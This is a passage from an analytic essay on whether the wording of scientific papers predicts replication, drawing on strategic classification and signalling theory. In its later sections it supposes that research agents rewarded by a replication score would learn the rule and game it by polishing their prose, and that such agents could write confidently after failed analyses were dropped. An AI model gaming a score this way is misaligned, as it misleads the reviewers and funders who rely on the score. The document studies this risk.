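The positivity list has the same problem. Its most frequent words were "positive", "value" and "greater", which researchers need for sentences such as "the correlation was positive" and "the value was greater in the control group". "Positive" counts towards both certainty and positive emotion, although the two categories have opposite associations with replication.

Clout has the weakest support of the three. Neither kind of plural pronoun is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and neither is LIWC's affiliation category, which includes "we", "our" and "social". LIWC's overall clout score had a coefficient of −0.259 with a standard error of 0.187 (p is about 0.17). Also, "they" in a psychology paper often refers to the participants, and then it has little to do with the authors' standing.

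### Hedging

Coefficients for "tentative", the LIWC category closest to hedging, are in the supplement rather than in the article's two tables of results. For the focal study, the coefficient was −0.057 (standard error 0.147), and the LASSO regression set its weight to zero.

Our average study had a 42% chance of replicating, and one standard deviation more tentative language would lower the predicted chance to about 41% (95% confidence interval about 34% to 48%). We found no association between tentative language and replication, but we can't rule out a moderate one in either direction. The coefficient was slightly positive in full papers (0.083) and slightly negative in abstracts (−0.135), and neither was close to significant.

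The article's results are weak evidence that hedging goes with failed replication, although it describes failed studies as vague. Its future-tense category includes the hedges "may" and "might", but also "then", "will", "predicted" and "expected", so an author who often writes "we predicted that" will score high on it without hedging. The category as a whole is also not significant at the 0.05 level (p is about 0.09). Another category, which includes "would", "could" and "should", had a coefficient close to zero.

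This study therefore gives no direct support to the idea that hedged papers replicate less often, or to the opposite idea that cautious authors are more reliable. The certainty result doesn't provide that support either, because using many exact words is different from using few hedges. For example, the sentence "all of these differences may be due to chance" contains both an exact word ("all") and a hedge ("may").

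### How much weight the list can bear

In the supplement, Herzenstein and colleagues list single-feature results for 65 features of the focal study, not counting story structure. Eight have a p-value below 0.05: quantifiers, prepositions, certainty, positive emotion, anxiety, abstraction, semicolons, and words about touch and feeling.

If none of the 65 features were related to replication, we would still expect about three to pass by chance, and eight passed. If the tests were independent, chance would produce eight or more only about 2% of the time. But the categories overlap, which makes large clusters of chance results more likely. For example, the abstraction index is partly a count of quantifiers and prepositions with the sign reversed, so it adds little to the results for those two categories.

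The count suggests that something in the text is related to replication, but it doesn't identify which features matter. A strict correction for 65 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0008, and the smallest in the list is about 0.006, so no individual feature passes.

Semicolons had the strongest association with failure, with a coefficient of −0.479. The statistical evidence for this association is slightly better than the evidence for positive emotion, which has a more plausible explanation. Even so, few people would conclude that semicolons make a finding less reliable, or that deleting them would help.

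Some of the other features look more like subject matter than style. The most common words in the anxiety category were "aversion" and "pressure", and the touch category included "round", "hand" and "weight". An economics experiment with several rounds of a game would score high on touch. The researchers controlled for keywords, but controlling for a few broad keywords can't remove every difference in topic.

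Quantifiers and certainty words are the most consistent predictors of successful replication. Both had positive coefficients with p-values below 0.05 in the focal study, the full paper and the abstract. The coefficient for positive emotion was less consistent: it was −0.425 in the focal study, −0.198 in the full paper and slightly positive in the abstract. The three tests aren't independent because all of the text comes from the same papers, but a result that appears in all three is a little more trustworthy.

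Herzenstein and colleagues did not preregister their own analysis, although the replications they studied were preregistered. They began with all the LIWC categories instead of a few specific hypotheses and interpreted the results afterwards, which left them a lot of freedom in how to explain them. For example, in the abstraction index, a high number of articles counts as a sign of concrete writing, but when articles went with failure in the LASSO regression, the researchers took them as a sign of vagueness. They explain that they mean "a" and "an", but the category they measured also includes "the".

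Exploratory work is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, and the list is best treated as a set of them until someone repeats the analysis on new studies. The researchers recommend doing so when more replications are available, and they have published their code and processed data. Yang and colleagues earlier found no bias from persuasion words, which is another reason for caution about the claim that persuasive writing goes with failed replication.

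### The language of fraudulent papers

Older studies examine whether scientists write differently when they have faked their data. Most claims that fail to replicate come from honest researchers, but Herzenstein and colleagues use findings about deception to interpret their own, so it helps to know how well the two sets of findings agree.

The work began with a study of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who had published many papers with invented data. In *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud*, Markowitz and Hancock (2014) found that Stapel used fewer adjectives in his fraudulent papers than in his genuine ones.

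In *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science*, Markowitz and Hancock (2016) compared 253 papers retracted for data fraud with 253 unretracted papers, matched by journal, year and, where possible, keywords. Most of the papers were biomedical. They scored each paper on an obfuscation index that rises with jargon, abstraction and causal terms such as "depend", and falls with readability and positive-emotion words. The fraudulent papers scored higher on the index and differed in the expected direction on all five components.

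The difference was too small to help much in detecting fraud. A model with the five parts as inputs classified 57.2% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and it wrongly flagged 46% of the genuine papers.

A decade later, Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, repeated the comparison on 800 fraudulent and 800 control papers from 2013 to 2025, using language models to identify the cases of fraud from retraction notices. The index was again higher in fraudulent papers, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and four of its five parts differed in the same direction as before. The fifth, readability, reversed. Fraudulent papers were now easier to read than the controls, and this difference was larger than the difference in the index as a whole. Fraudulent papers also had about 3.5 more references than the controls in the older set, but slightly fewer in the newer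 one.

Markowitz suggests that paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers, may write simple, formulaic prose, though he calls this speculative. Whatever the cause, a wording feature that indicated fraud in one period indicated its absence in the next.

The table sets these results beside those for replication.

| Feature | Fraudulent papers, 1973–2013 | Fraudulent papers, 2013–2025 | Studies that failed to replicate |
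|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | higher | higher | higher |
| Positive words | fewer | fewer | more |
| Readability | lower | higher | no clear difference |
| Causal terms | more | more | no clear difference |
| Obfuscation index | higher | higher | no clear difference |

Only abstraction points the same way in all three columns. Positive words point in opposite directions for fraud and for failed replication. So do adjectives, which were rarer in fraudulent papers but were linked to failed replication in Herzenstein and colleagues' LASSO regression. The fraud papers are mostly biomedical and the replications come from psychology and economics, which may explain some of the conflict. Still, fraudulent papers and papers that fail to replicate don't seem to share a general style.

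Braud and Søgaard (2017) looked more directly at hedges in *Is writing style predictive of scientific fraud?*, which reanalyzed the 506 papers from the 2016 study. They showed that the original method of testing probably overstated accuracy a little. Simple counts of individual words reached 71.7% accuracy, much better than the obfuscation measures.

A model that used only a list of 121 hedges and similar words was right 54.1% of the time. With 506 papers, that is less than two standard errors above guessing. "Assume", "practically" and "occasionally" were more common in genuine papers, while "conceivably" was more common in fraudulent ones. Braud and Søgaard suggest that fraudulent authors hedge differently, not simply more or less. But about six of the 121 words would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance, and the lowest p-value, 0.006 for "assume", is weak evidence after that many tests.

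## What the wording signal may be measuring

Herzenstein and colleagues found that a paper's text slightly improves predictions of replication, but counting words can't show why authors chose them. At least four explanations fit the results. If the wording reflects authors' doubts about their own data, the association could disappear when someone else writes the paper. The association could also be due to chance, in which case rewriting would remove no real information about replication.

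### Four explanations

Herzenstein and colleagues favour the explanation that wording reflects authors' private doubts about their results. Authors know things they don't report, such as a pilot study that failed, or an effect that appeared only after they excluded some participants. An author who is partly aware that a result is shaky may unintentionally describe it more vaguely. Similarly, the wording of loan applications helps predict default even when the lender already has the borrower's credit score. If private doubt explains the signal, the same author should write differently about solid and shaky studies, and the wording should improve predictions even for a reader who already has all the reported statistics.

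Strong results may also just be easier to describe. "Recall improved in all four groups" is short and exact. "Recall improved among older participants, although mainly in the second session" has more qualifications because the result is messier, though its author may believe it completely. If this is the explanation, two people who wrote up the same data would choose similar words whatever their doubts, and the wording would add little for a reader who had the full results.

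Wording could also stand in for a paper's journal, subfield or period. For example, if personality psychologists write differently from social psychologists and produce findings that replicate more often, their style will predict replication even if it is unrelated to replication within either subfield. If this explains the signal, the association should shrink among papers from the same journal and years, and a model trained on one subfield should predict poorly in another.

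Finally, some of the association may come from chance or from mistakes in the data. If so, it should weaken when researchers test it on new studies or correct the mistakes.

All four could be partly right, and different word categories could have different explanations.

### Studies from the same article

Authors may trust one study in a paper more than another, so Herzenstein and colleagues expected the passage about the repeated study to be more informative than the whole paper. Adding style measures from that passage to the metadata improved the AUC in 64.5% of random splits, compared with 55.4% for style measures from the whole paper. The average AUCs were close, at 0.713 and 0.702.

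The difference is consistent with authors privately doubting their results, but also with some results being easier to describe, since the passage about a study contains its results. It is slight evidence against the journal explanation, because a journal's house style should show in the whole paper.

Comparing studies within one article is a better way to rule out differences between authors and journals. Herzenstein and colleagues found six articles with at least one study that replicated and at least one that didn't. They compared 62 text features between the two groups of studies using Cohen's d, which divides an average difference by a measure of its spread. For 26 features, d was above 0.3, and 20 of those differed in the same direction as in the main analysis. The researchers conclude that authors' intuition about each study shows in how they describe it.

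They also call the comparison cursory and say that six articles are too few for formal testing. The count of 26 is weak evidence because, with six pairs, random variation often produces a d above 0.3. If d is calculated from the spread of the paired differences, and these are roughly normal, about 31 of the 62 features would pass even if wording had nothing to do with replication, which is more than the researchers found.

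The agreement in direction is more interesting, because if each of the 26 features were equally likely to point either way, independently of the others, 20 or more would match the main analysis only about 0.5% of the time. But the word categories overlap, so one unusual article could move several features at once. The sibling studies are also among the 299 that set the expected directions, although they are a small part of that set.

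If the difference in wording is real, the authors may have felt surer of the studies that replicated, or may just have had cleaner results to describe. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it holds the authors and the journal constant, but not the evidence. The studies that replicated also had lower p-values (d = 0.769) and larger effects (d = 0.47) than their counterparts.

The two explanations also overlap. An author who sees a p-value of .049 may feel uneasy and show it in the wording, but readers can see the p-value too. The author's doubt therefore helps prediction only when it comes from something the paper leaves out.

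The main analysis offers some evidence of that, since text still improved the predictions when the model also had the p-value, effect size and number of participants. But these figures describe one test, not whether the follow-up tests agreed with it or how many conditions behaved as expected, and either could affect both the wording and the chance of replication. A better test would be to ask authors how confident they were when they submitted a paper, or to have writers who had no part in the study write up the same results. If the outsiders' wording predicted replication equally well, the authors' doubt would not be needed to explain the signal.

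The explanation based on private doubt is also too flexible. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that researchers with weak studies use fewer certainty words because they are honest enough to let their doubts show, and more positive words to make up for the weak evidence. Both are possible, even in the same person. But if doubt can make a paper either more restrained or more promotional, almost any difference in tone will fit the explanation afterwards.

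It also isn't obvious whose doubt a paper would express, since more than 90% of the studies had several authors, and referees and editors influence the published text too. Herzenstein and colleagues reply that heavily edited text can still be informative, and point to company filings whose language is associated with later stock returns and with fraud. The filings support that claim, but the information in edited text need not reflect anyone's doubts.

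Their discussion also mentions the possibility that careful researchers both run better studies and describe them in more detail. This explanation wouldn't require researchers to doubt a particular result. It predicts larger differences between researchers than between siblings, but six articles are too few to tell which differences are larger.

### Journals, subfields and periods

Herzenstein and colleagues controlled for discipline, publication year and subject keywords to separate style from topic. Among the 275 psychology studies alone, adding all the text raised the AUC from 0.686 to 0.717, nearly the same gain as in the full sample, so differences between psychology and economics can't explain it. Text also improved predictions when the researchers trained the model on older papers and tested it on newer ones, which probably wouldn't have happened if wording reflected nothing but a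 paper's publication date.

These checks could miss finer differences between studies. The article lists discipline but not journal among its controls, and two laboratories can use different methods even when their papers share every keyword. The story scores have the same problem. According to Herzenstein and colleagues, research that starts from a theory may naturally read more like a story than exploratory work does. If so, their result for cognitive tension could reflect the kind of research rather than an effort to persuade.

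The problem is worse for the model that scored 14,126 psychology papers, because its creators reported averages for whole subfields. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos point out that the journal largely determines a paper's subfield in that analysis. A journal's prestige, house style and rules about text can therefore affect the subfield's score. When they rebuilt the model with cleaned data, the average for developmental psychology rose noticeably, although the field itself had not changed.

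Other researchers have used these scores as evidence. *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology* cites them alongside the Open Science Collaboration's project, in which 36% of replications had significant results, and says the two give a similar picture. But the model learned partly from that project's outcomes, so some similarity was to be expected, and the scores don't independently confirm the project's findings.

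### Duplicate papers

Mottelson and Kontogiorgos also found that 37 of the 388 entries used to train the model were duplicates and that three had conflicting labels. The table compares the published model with their two reconstructions.

| | Published model | Direct rerun | Cleaned and retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 388 | 388 | 348 |
| Duplicates | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Conflicting labels | 3 | 3 | 0 |
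| AUC | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 63% | 70% |
| Language features correlated with scores | n/a | 34% | 40% |

Duplicates can make a model look better than it is. If one copy of a paper is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model can get the second right by matching it to the first. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in at least 294 studies across 17 fields. When they corrected it in research on predicting civil wars, complex machine-learning models no longer did better than older statistical methods.

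Seeing copies of 37 entries could have added a few points to the model's accuracy, but couldn't by itself have made guesswork look 68% accurate. If the model got those 37 right only because it had seen the copies, and was right about 65% of the rest, its measured accuracy would be about 68%, the published figure. If it was right about only half of the rest, its measured accuracy would be about 55%.

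The results also give no sign that the model depended on the duplicates. The direct rerun kept them and did worse than the published model, while the cleaned version did better. But the cleaned version also had other changes, including tuning, and a gain from tuning could hide a loss from cleaning. Running one unchanged model with and without the duplicates would settle this.

The three conflicting labels may not be mistakes. They came from papers that several teams had tried to replicate, with different results, which is bound to happen when chance partly determines the outcome of each attempt.

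Data errors therefore seem unlikely to explain the text model's overall performance. Chance may well explain the results for many of the individual word categories, none of which was significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

### What the scores correlate with

Wu and colleagues took correlations with p-values and sample sizes as a sign that their model was detecting something real. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos applied the same reasoning to style. They calculated 220 language features for 100 papers and found that 75 features correlated with the model's scores at the 0.05 level, when chance alone would produce about 11. After correction for multiple tests, five remained significant. One was the number of named entities, such as people, places and organizations, with a correlation of −0.45.

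They conclude that the correlations suggest the model learns from language style. AI Snake Oil makes the stronger claim that the model "relied on the style of language", which the evidence doesn't establish.

A hypothetical model could use a single word, giving a score of 0.6 to papers that contain "questionnaire" and 0.4 to all others. If questionnaire studies tend to be longer, they will have more nouns, and the scores will correlate with the number of nouns even though the model never counts them. Adding 200 nouns to a paper that scores 0.4 would not change its score unless one of them was "questionnaire".

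The real model's inputs included thousands of words, many of which could indicate a method, topic or journal that also has its own style. The correlation with named entities may not reflect style either, because a study of voters in six countries has to name the countries. The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' original argument, since scores can correlate with sample size just because certain methods use larger samples. Altmejd and colleagues say that the correlations in their own model, which didn't use prose, do not identify causes, and that changing research practices could have unknown consequences.

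Correlations with a model's scores also can't show whether style is related to replication. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos describe the number of nouns as unrelated to replicability, but they compared it with the model's predictions, not with replication outcomes. Herzenstein and colleagues compared wording with outcomes, and their results suggest that some features of style may help predict replication.

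### Persuasion words

These results are compatible with the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that their model showed no bias from persuasion or novelty words, mainly because the researchers measured different things.

Herzenstein and colleagues write about persuasion, but they infer it from positive words, plural pronouns and story structure. Their positivity category includes ordinary terms such as "value", which are not obviously persuasive. The features associated with successful replication, such as quantifiers and prepositions, have even less to do with persuasion. Words like "each" or "of" could therefore affect a model's predictions even if "remarkable" and "unexpected" had no effect.

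Yang and colleagues tested whether certain words biased a model's predictions, while Herzenstein and colleagues tested whether words were associated with replication after controlling for the metadata. Words can be related to replication without affecting a particular model, for example because it was trained on too few papers to detect the pattern. The original training set had 96 papers, too few for a correlation weaker than about 0.2 to be statistically significant.

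Herzenstein and colleagues also cite the earlier work's finding that papers that fail to replicate contain more rare combinations of words. Counting persuasive words would not detect this pattern. It might be a matter of style, or unusual studies might both need unusual phrases and be harder to replicate.

### The dispute over the model

The letter by Mottelson and Kontogiorgos appeared alongside a broader critique. In *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability*, Crockett, Bai and colleagues (2023) objected to using such models in general. Two of the critique's five authors also wrote the AI Snake Oil post summarizing it.

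Crockett and colleagues' first concern is the size of the training set. Lee reports that they estimate it to be orders of magnitude smaller than the sets used for far simpler tasks, and warn that this may inflate the measured accuracy. A small experiment is more likely to be published if it happens to find a large effect, and so is a model if it happens to do well on a small test.

Lee adds that the shortage of data also affected the choice of label. The replication team's verdict was available for every study, so Yang and colleagues could combine 413 studies for training and testing. Lee argues that the pressure to enlarge a dataset can lead researchers to choose a measure that doesn't suit their purpose.

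The model may also fail on papers unlike those it was trained on. Its creators suggested using it for studies that are especially hard to repeat, such as those that take years or need participants who are difficult to find. AI Snake Oil replies that these studies are even more likely to differ from the training papers. So the model would be least trustworthy for these studies.

Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos*. AI Snake Oil, which gives one side's account of the exchange, says that the reply didn't engage with the substance of the critique and that it mistook a book about race and technology for a Jim Crow law.

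The Center for Open Science's contest gives some support to the objection about unfamiliar papers, because the returning teams improved once they had outcomes from the same programme as the claims they were scoring. But teams could use any method, so the contest doesn't show that wording in particular had failed to carry over to unfamiliar papers.

The letter also objects that people could easily game such a model, especially if it affected funding. Kellogg Insight reports that Uzzi has described it as a tool for funding agencies, among others. The post cites the style correlations as support and concludes that authors could raise their scores by changing their style. That follows only if the model responds to style. Even if it doesn't, a model that reads only text must respond to something in the text, so authors might still raise their scores by describing their methods in different words.

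### When an AI system writes the paper

Yang and colleagues trained a model on papers written by people, and Herzenstein and colleagues counted words in papers that people had also written. If the wording in those papers reflected their authors' private doubts, a research agent's prose may not contain the same information.

A human author's doubt usually comes from having done the work. Someone who spent a month trying to get an effect will remember that month while writing the discussion. A research agent may split the analysis and the writing between models. If one model runs twelve analyses and passes only the successful one to a second model, the second has no reason to write cautiously, because it never received the eleven failures.

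A single language model could run the analyses and write the paper, with the failed analyses still in its context. Those failures might then affect its wording, as they affect a person's. But a language model can also write a confident results section for almost any table of numbers, because it has learned from published papers how such sections sound. Its choice of "demonstrates" over "suggests" might depend on the data, the journal style it was imitating or its instructions.

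Machine-written text can also contain odd wording for reasons that don't apply to human authors. Herzenstein and colleagues mention fake research written by AI that used "colossal information" where a scientist would write "big data". The phrase is a useful clue that a machine produced the text, but readers can't use it to judge how sure anyone was of the result.

The other explanations are not much more reassuring. If strong results are easier to describe, an agent's wording might still reflect the strength of its results, but only if it describes messy results as messily as a person would. If wording is a proxy for journal or subfield, a predictor could mistake an agent's default style for that of the human field it most resembles. If the association was due to chance, there is no reason to expect it to reappear.

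Researchers can test whether a language model's verbal confidence tracks correctness by asking it questions with known answers and checking whether the answers that sound more confident are right more often. Good results on such a test might not extend to research claims. The capital of Australia may have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, and that repetition could make its answer both correct and confident. A new finding has no such history, and whether it holds up depends on the data and on how many analyses the agent tried before it found something to report.

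A direct test would take a few hundred claims from research agents, check each one on new data, and see whether certainty words, quantifiers and the other wording features separated the claims that held up from those that didn't. The agent could also estimate the probability that each claim would hold up before the new data arrived. If an agent has useful information about how solid a result is, asking for a probability and checking it against the outcome is a more direct way to measure that information than inferring it from wording features such as the number of prepositions.

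## When a freely changeable feature stops carrying information

Employers, banks and schools also judge people by features that those people can change. For decades, economists and computer scientists have studied when such features stay informative. This depends mostly on which people find the features easy to change.

### Costly signals

The standard account is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't observe applicants' productivity before hiring them, so it has to go by features such as age and education. In Spence's terms, signals are features that applicants can change, and indices are features they can't. Wording is a signal in this sense, but so is sample size, since a researcher can pay for more participants.

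In Spence's main example, workers in one group are each worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are each worth 2, regardless of education. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a cutoff and 1 to everyone else. If the cutoff is 1.5 units, a less productive worker who reaches it is left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without education. A more productive worker is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so only the more productive workers get the education. The employer then finds that the educated workers are worth 2 and has no reason to change the rule. Any cutoff between 1 and 2 has the same result.

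Now suppose education costs everyone 0.5 per unit. Both groups study up to the cutoff, and the employer can no longer tell them apart. Spence concludes that a signal can't separate good applicants from bad ones unless it costs the bad ones more.

P-values come fairly close to meeting this condition. A researcher who tests a real effect with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting it) needs 1.25 experiments on average to get a significant result in the predicted direction. If there is no effect, each experiment has a 2.5% chance of producing such a result, so the researcher needs about 40. Someone who tries many analyses on the same data can get one with fewer experiments, but a false claim still usually takes more work to support than a true one.

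Wording may once have met the condition slightly. Spence's signaling costs include psychological ones, and a researcher who knows that a result is shaky may feel uncomfortable writing "demonstrates". But asking a language model for a more confident draft is equally easy whether the finding is solid or not.

### Choosing features to suit the score

Computer scientists call the same problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a scoring rule, and a Contestant, who may change some features before the Jury applies it. In the notation of later work, a Contestant with features x picks new features x′ to maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f is the score and c is the cost of the change.

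Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because children with more books at home tend to do better at school. Parents can respond by buying books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants families that already owned more than 50 books, admission is worth 2 units to a family, and each book costs 0.1 units. Families will buy up to 19 books, since a twentieth would use up the whole gain. The school can therefore set the cutoff at 70 and admit exactly the families it wanted. If books cost 0.01 units, families will buy up to 199, and the cutoff has to be 250. If books are free, no cutoff works because every family can reach it.

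A replication predictor has much less room to raise its cutoff, because only so many certainty words fit in a paper. It could reach the highest usable cutoff well before rewriting took no effort. Raising the cutoff also burdens honest people, such as the family with 55 books that now has to buy 15 more.

The school also needs to know what books cost. Hardt and colleagues can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form they call separable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that this form makes it free to move in at least one direction between any two sets of features, which seems unrealistic. This is close to true for wording, but it doesn't help, because both directions are nearly free. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the result that finding the best rule is computationally intractable with more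 general costs.

Keeping the rule secret is only a partial defence. Hardt and colleagues point out that a rule can leak, and that outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. A research agent rewarded for a high score would learn the rule from those decisions.

### Gaming and improvement

People can respond to a score in ways that improve the outcome as well. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish this improvement from gaming, which raises the score but leaves the outcome unchanged. They measure improvement as the average outcome after people respond to the scoring rule minus the average outcome before.

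Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that prefers job applicants who have contributed to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get the job will also improve. If good programmers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without improving their programming. The same data can fit both explanations, and Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that rewards improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the outcome.

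Changing a report's wording doesn't change the study's chance of replicating, so turning the hedged report of the charity experiment into the boosted one, or the reverse, is gaming by this definition. Such a change isn't necessarily dishonest. An author who replaces "participants" with "all 120 participants" may raise the score without changing the study, but the added detail is still useful to readers.

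### A worked example

The damage from gaming can range from none to a great deal, depending on who does it. The figures below are new calculations based on two AUCs from Herzenstein and colleagues, not published results.

Suppose a score has an evidential part, E, and a wording part, T. Both follow normal distributions with the same variance for replicating and non-replicating claims, and within each group E and T are independent. Call the gap between the two groups' averages d, measured in standard deviations. Then

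AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 is there because AUC compares two random claims, and the difference between two independent scores varies √2 times as much as one score. With the best possible weights, the two parts combine as d² = dE² + dT².

Metadata stands in for evidence (E) here, although it also includes citations and other context. The metadata model's AUC of 0.696 gives dE ≈ 0.725. Adding all the text (T) raised the AUC to 0.7245, which gives a combined d ≈ 0.843. The text's separate contribution is therefore dT = √(0.843² − 0.725²) ≈ 0.43, and the best score is about 0.73E + 0.43T.

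| What authors do to T | Remaining gap in T | AUC with the old weights | AUC with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Everyone raises it by 1 standard deviation | 0.43 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Everyone reaches the same value | 0 | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| Only non-replicating claims gain 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| Only non-replicating claims gain 1 | −0.57 | 0.593 | 0.743 |
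| Only non-replicating claims gain 1.65 | −1.22 | 0.500 | 0.843 |

All authors will raise T by the same amount if the score has no upper limit and the effort of raising T grows in the same way for everyone. For example, if raising T by s takes effort equivalent to s²/2 in score, each author gains 0.43s in score and does best to stop at s = 0.43, wherever they started. The ranking stays the same, but the probabilities become too high. Raising T by one standard deviation multiplies the predicted odds by about 1.54, so a claim with a 42% chance of replicating gets a prediction of 53%. This would affect the Brier score but not AUC.

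*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models people who are paid for accurate reports but also benefit when a report wins approval. It defines inflation as the report minus the truthful one. If approval never falls as the report rises, inflation is never negative, so the scorer knows the direction of the error. Subtracting the average inflation would correct every report only if inflation were the same for everyone, and it can differ from person to person.

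Everyone may instead reach the same ideal style, for example because rewriting takes no effort and extra certainty words stop helping beyond some point. T is then constant, and the AUC falls back to 0.696, its value when the model doesn't use the text.

Keeping the old weights makes predictions much worse when authors polish mainly the weaker claims. If polishing raises the style feature by one standard deviation for every non-replicating claim and leaves the other claims unchanged, the AUC falls to about 0.59. At 1.65 standard deviations, the whole score is no better than guessing, even though E is as informative as before.

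That pattern is extreme, because no author knows for certain which claims will fail. But in the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, a Contestant who already passes has no reason to change anything. If a journal or funder used a cutoff, authors would mostly polish the claims that scored below it, which fail more often. Keeping T becomes worse than dropping it if polishing shifts T by an average of 0.23 standard deviations more for non-replicating claims than for the others. This would happen if authors polished roughly 43% of the non-replicating claims and 20% of the others by one standard deviation each. These shift sizes are assumptions, but experiments that rewrite papers can measure them.

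*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern in real data from social media accounts. It rewrote bots' tweets to match human ones in their use of links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. The AUC of a classifier that used only content fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The AUC stayed at 0.981 for a classifier that used only behaviour, and at 0.984 for one that used both, because the combined classifier relied mostly on behaviour. A replication predictor has nothing as reliable to use instead, since the metadata model's AUC was only about 0.70.

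### Correlated features and detection

The example's least realistic assumption is that evidence and wording are independent, since much of the useful information in the text is probably also in the metadata. Allowing for this overlap makes the problem worse. Herzenstein and colleagues report AUCs of 0.696 for metadata, 0.703 for embeddings and 0.721 for both, which fit a correlation of about 0.6 between metadata and text among replicating claims and among non-replicating ones. The best score then puts more weight on text than before. Polishing non-replicating claims by one standard deviation lowers its AUC to about 0.56, and beyond a shift of 0.17 standard deviations it does worse than metadata alone. However, embeddings also encode topic and method, so an author who changed only the style might struggle to move them by a full standard deviation.

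The example also leaves out detection. If a scorer could recognise rewritten papers, it could ignore their wording or treat the rewriting itself as information. But authors also use language models to correct their English, and a penalty for every rewritten paper would affect them too. Authors can also respond to a detector, as they can to any other rule. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) examines the effects of detection when users behave strategically.

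### Retraining on the rewritten papers

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on papers written after authors learned to game it. This works very well in the last column of the table, where authors polish only the non-replicating claims, by one standard deviation. Polish then counts against a claim in the retrained model, and the AUC rises to 0.743, higher than before anyone gamed the model. But authors would then have a reason to remove the polish, which would make the new weights wrong.

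In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this cycle settles. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that people produce in response to it, so that retraining returns the same model. Retraining converges on such a model if the loss function (the measure of error) is smooth and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped), and if a small change in the model changes the data by a small enough amount. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

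The last condition may fail when authors can rewrite their papers effortlessly. If the model's weight on certainty words moves from slightly positive to slightly negative, these authors would switch from adding as many of the words as possible to deleting them all, so a tiny change in the model would change every paper.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a model for quantifying this. Each person has a natural value η, which the scorer wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The scorer sees only x = η + mβγ, where β is the weight on x in the score and m is how easy x is to manipulate, so more weight leads to more gaming. If η and γ are independent with variance 1, and the scorer corrects for the average shift, the mean squared error is (1 − β)² + m²β⁴.

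| How the scorer sets the weight | Weight, m = 1 | Error | Weight, m = 10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As if nobody will game it | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 100 |
| At the stable point of retraining | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| At the best value | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Ignores the feature | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Frankel and Kartik give the weights for m = 1, and the other figures follow from their formulas. The best weight is below the stable one because relying on a feature a little less also gives people less reason to distort it. The scorer has to commit to the lower weight, because once people respond to a weight of 0.59, the new data make 0.74 look better, and switching to it leads to more gaming. As m grows without limit, the best weight falls to zero.

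With m = 10, ordinary retraining doesn't reach the stable weight. If the scorer starts with a weight of 1, gaming dominates the data and the next regression cuts the weight to about 0.01. People then have almost no reason to game, so the data become clean and the following regression raises the weight to 0.99. The weight keeps swinging between nearly 1 and nearly 0 with further retraining.

*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) proposes adding a regularisation term to retraining so that it settles on the best rule instead of a merely stable one. This would help with a known pattern of gaming, but a scorer would still need new outcomes to learn from, and replication outcomes arrive slowly. SCORE took about seven years to produce its main results.

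How sharply people respond to a rule is partly an empirical question. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, show that no stable accept-or-reject rule exists if most people respond to it perfectly and even a few don't respond at all. But they doubt that people respond perfectly. Many US lenders used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff for their best loans, and perfect gaming would have left a gap just below 620 and a cluster at it. In data from 2003, the scores are spread smoothly. When Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that people aim at a slightly wrong target, stable rules do exist.

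They also describe a case where the cluster did appear. Teachers in New York who graded high school exit exams pushed students' scores just over the cutoff until the state reformed the grading. Unlike borrowers, the teachers knew the rule and controlled the result directly. A research agent trained on a replication score would be more like the teachers, so the reassuring evidence from credit scores may not apply to it.

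### When gaming is harmless or informative

In the model by Frankel and Kartik, the scorer loses no information if everyone has the same gaming ability, because the scorer can subtract a shift that is the same for everyone. Language models might bring authors closer to equal ability by giving them all the same editor. But the authors would all have to use it to about the same extent, and the editor would have to preserve the original differences in wording between papers rather than give them all the same style.

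The scorer also loses no information if people with better results find the signal easier to produce, which is Spence's condition again. Readers could then allow for the extra effort that everyone makes and still recognise the better results. Rewriting by a language model doesn't meet this condition, since the effort it takes doesn't depend on the result.

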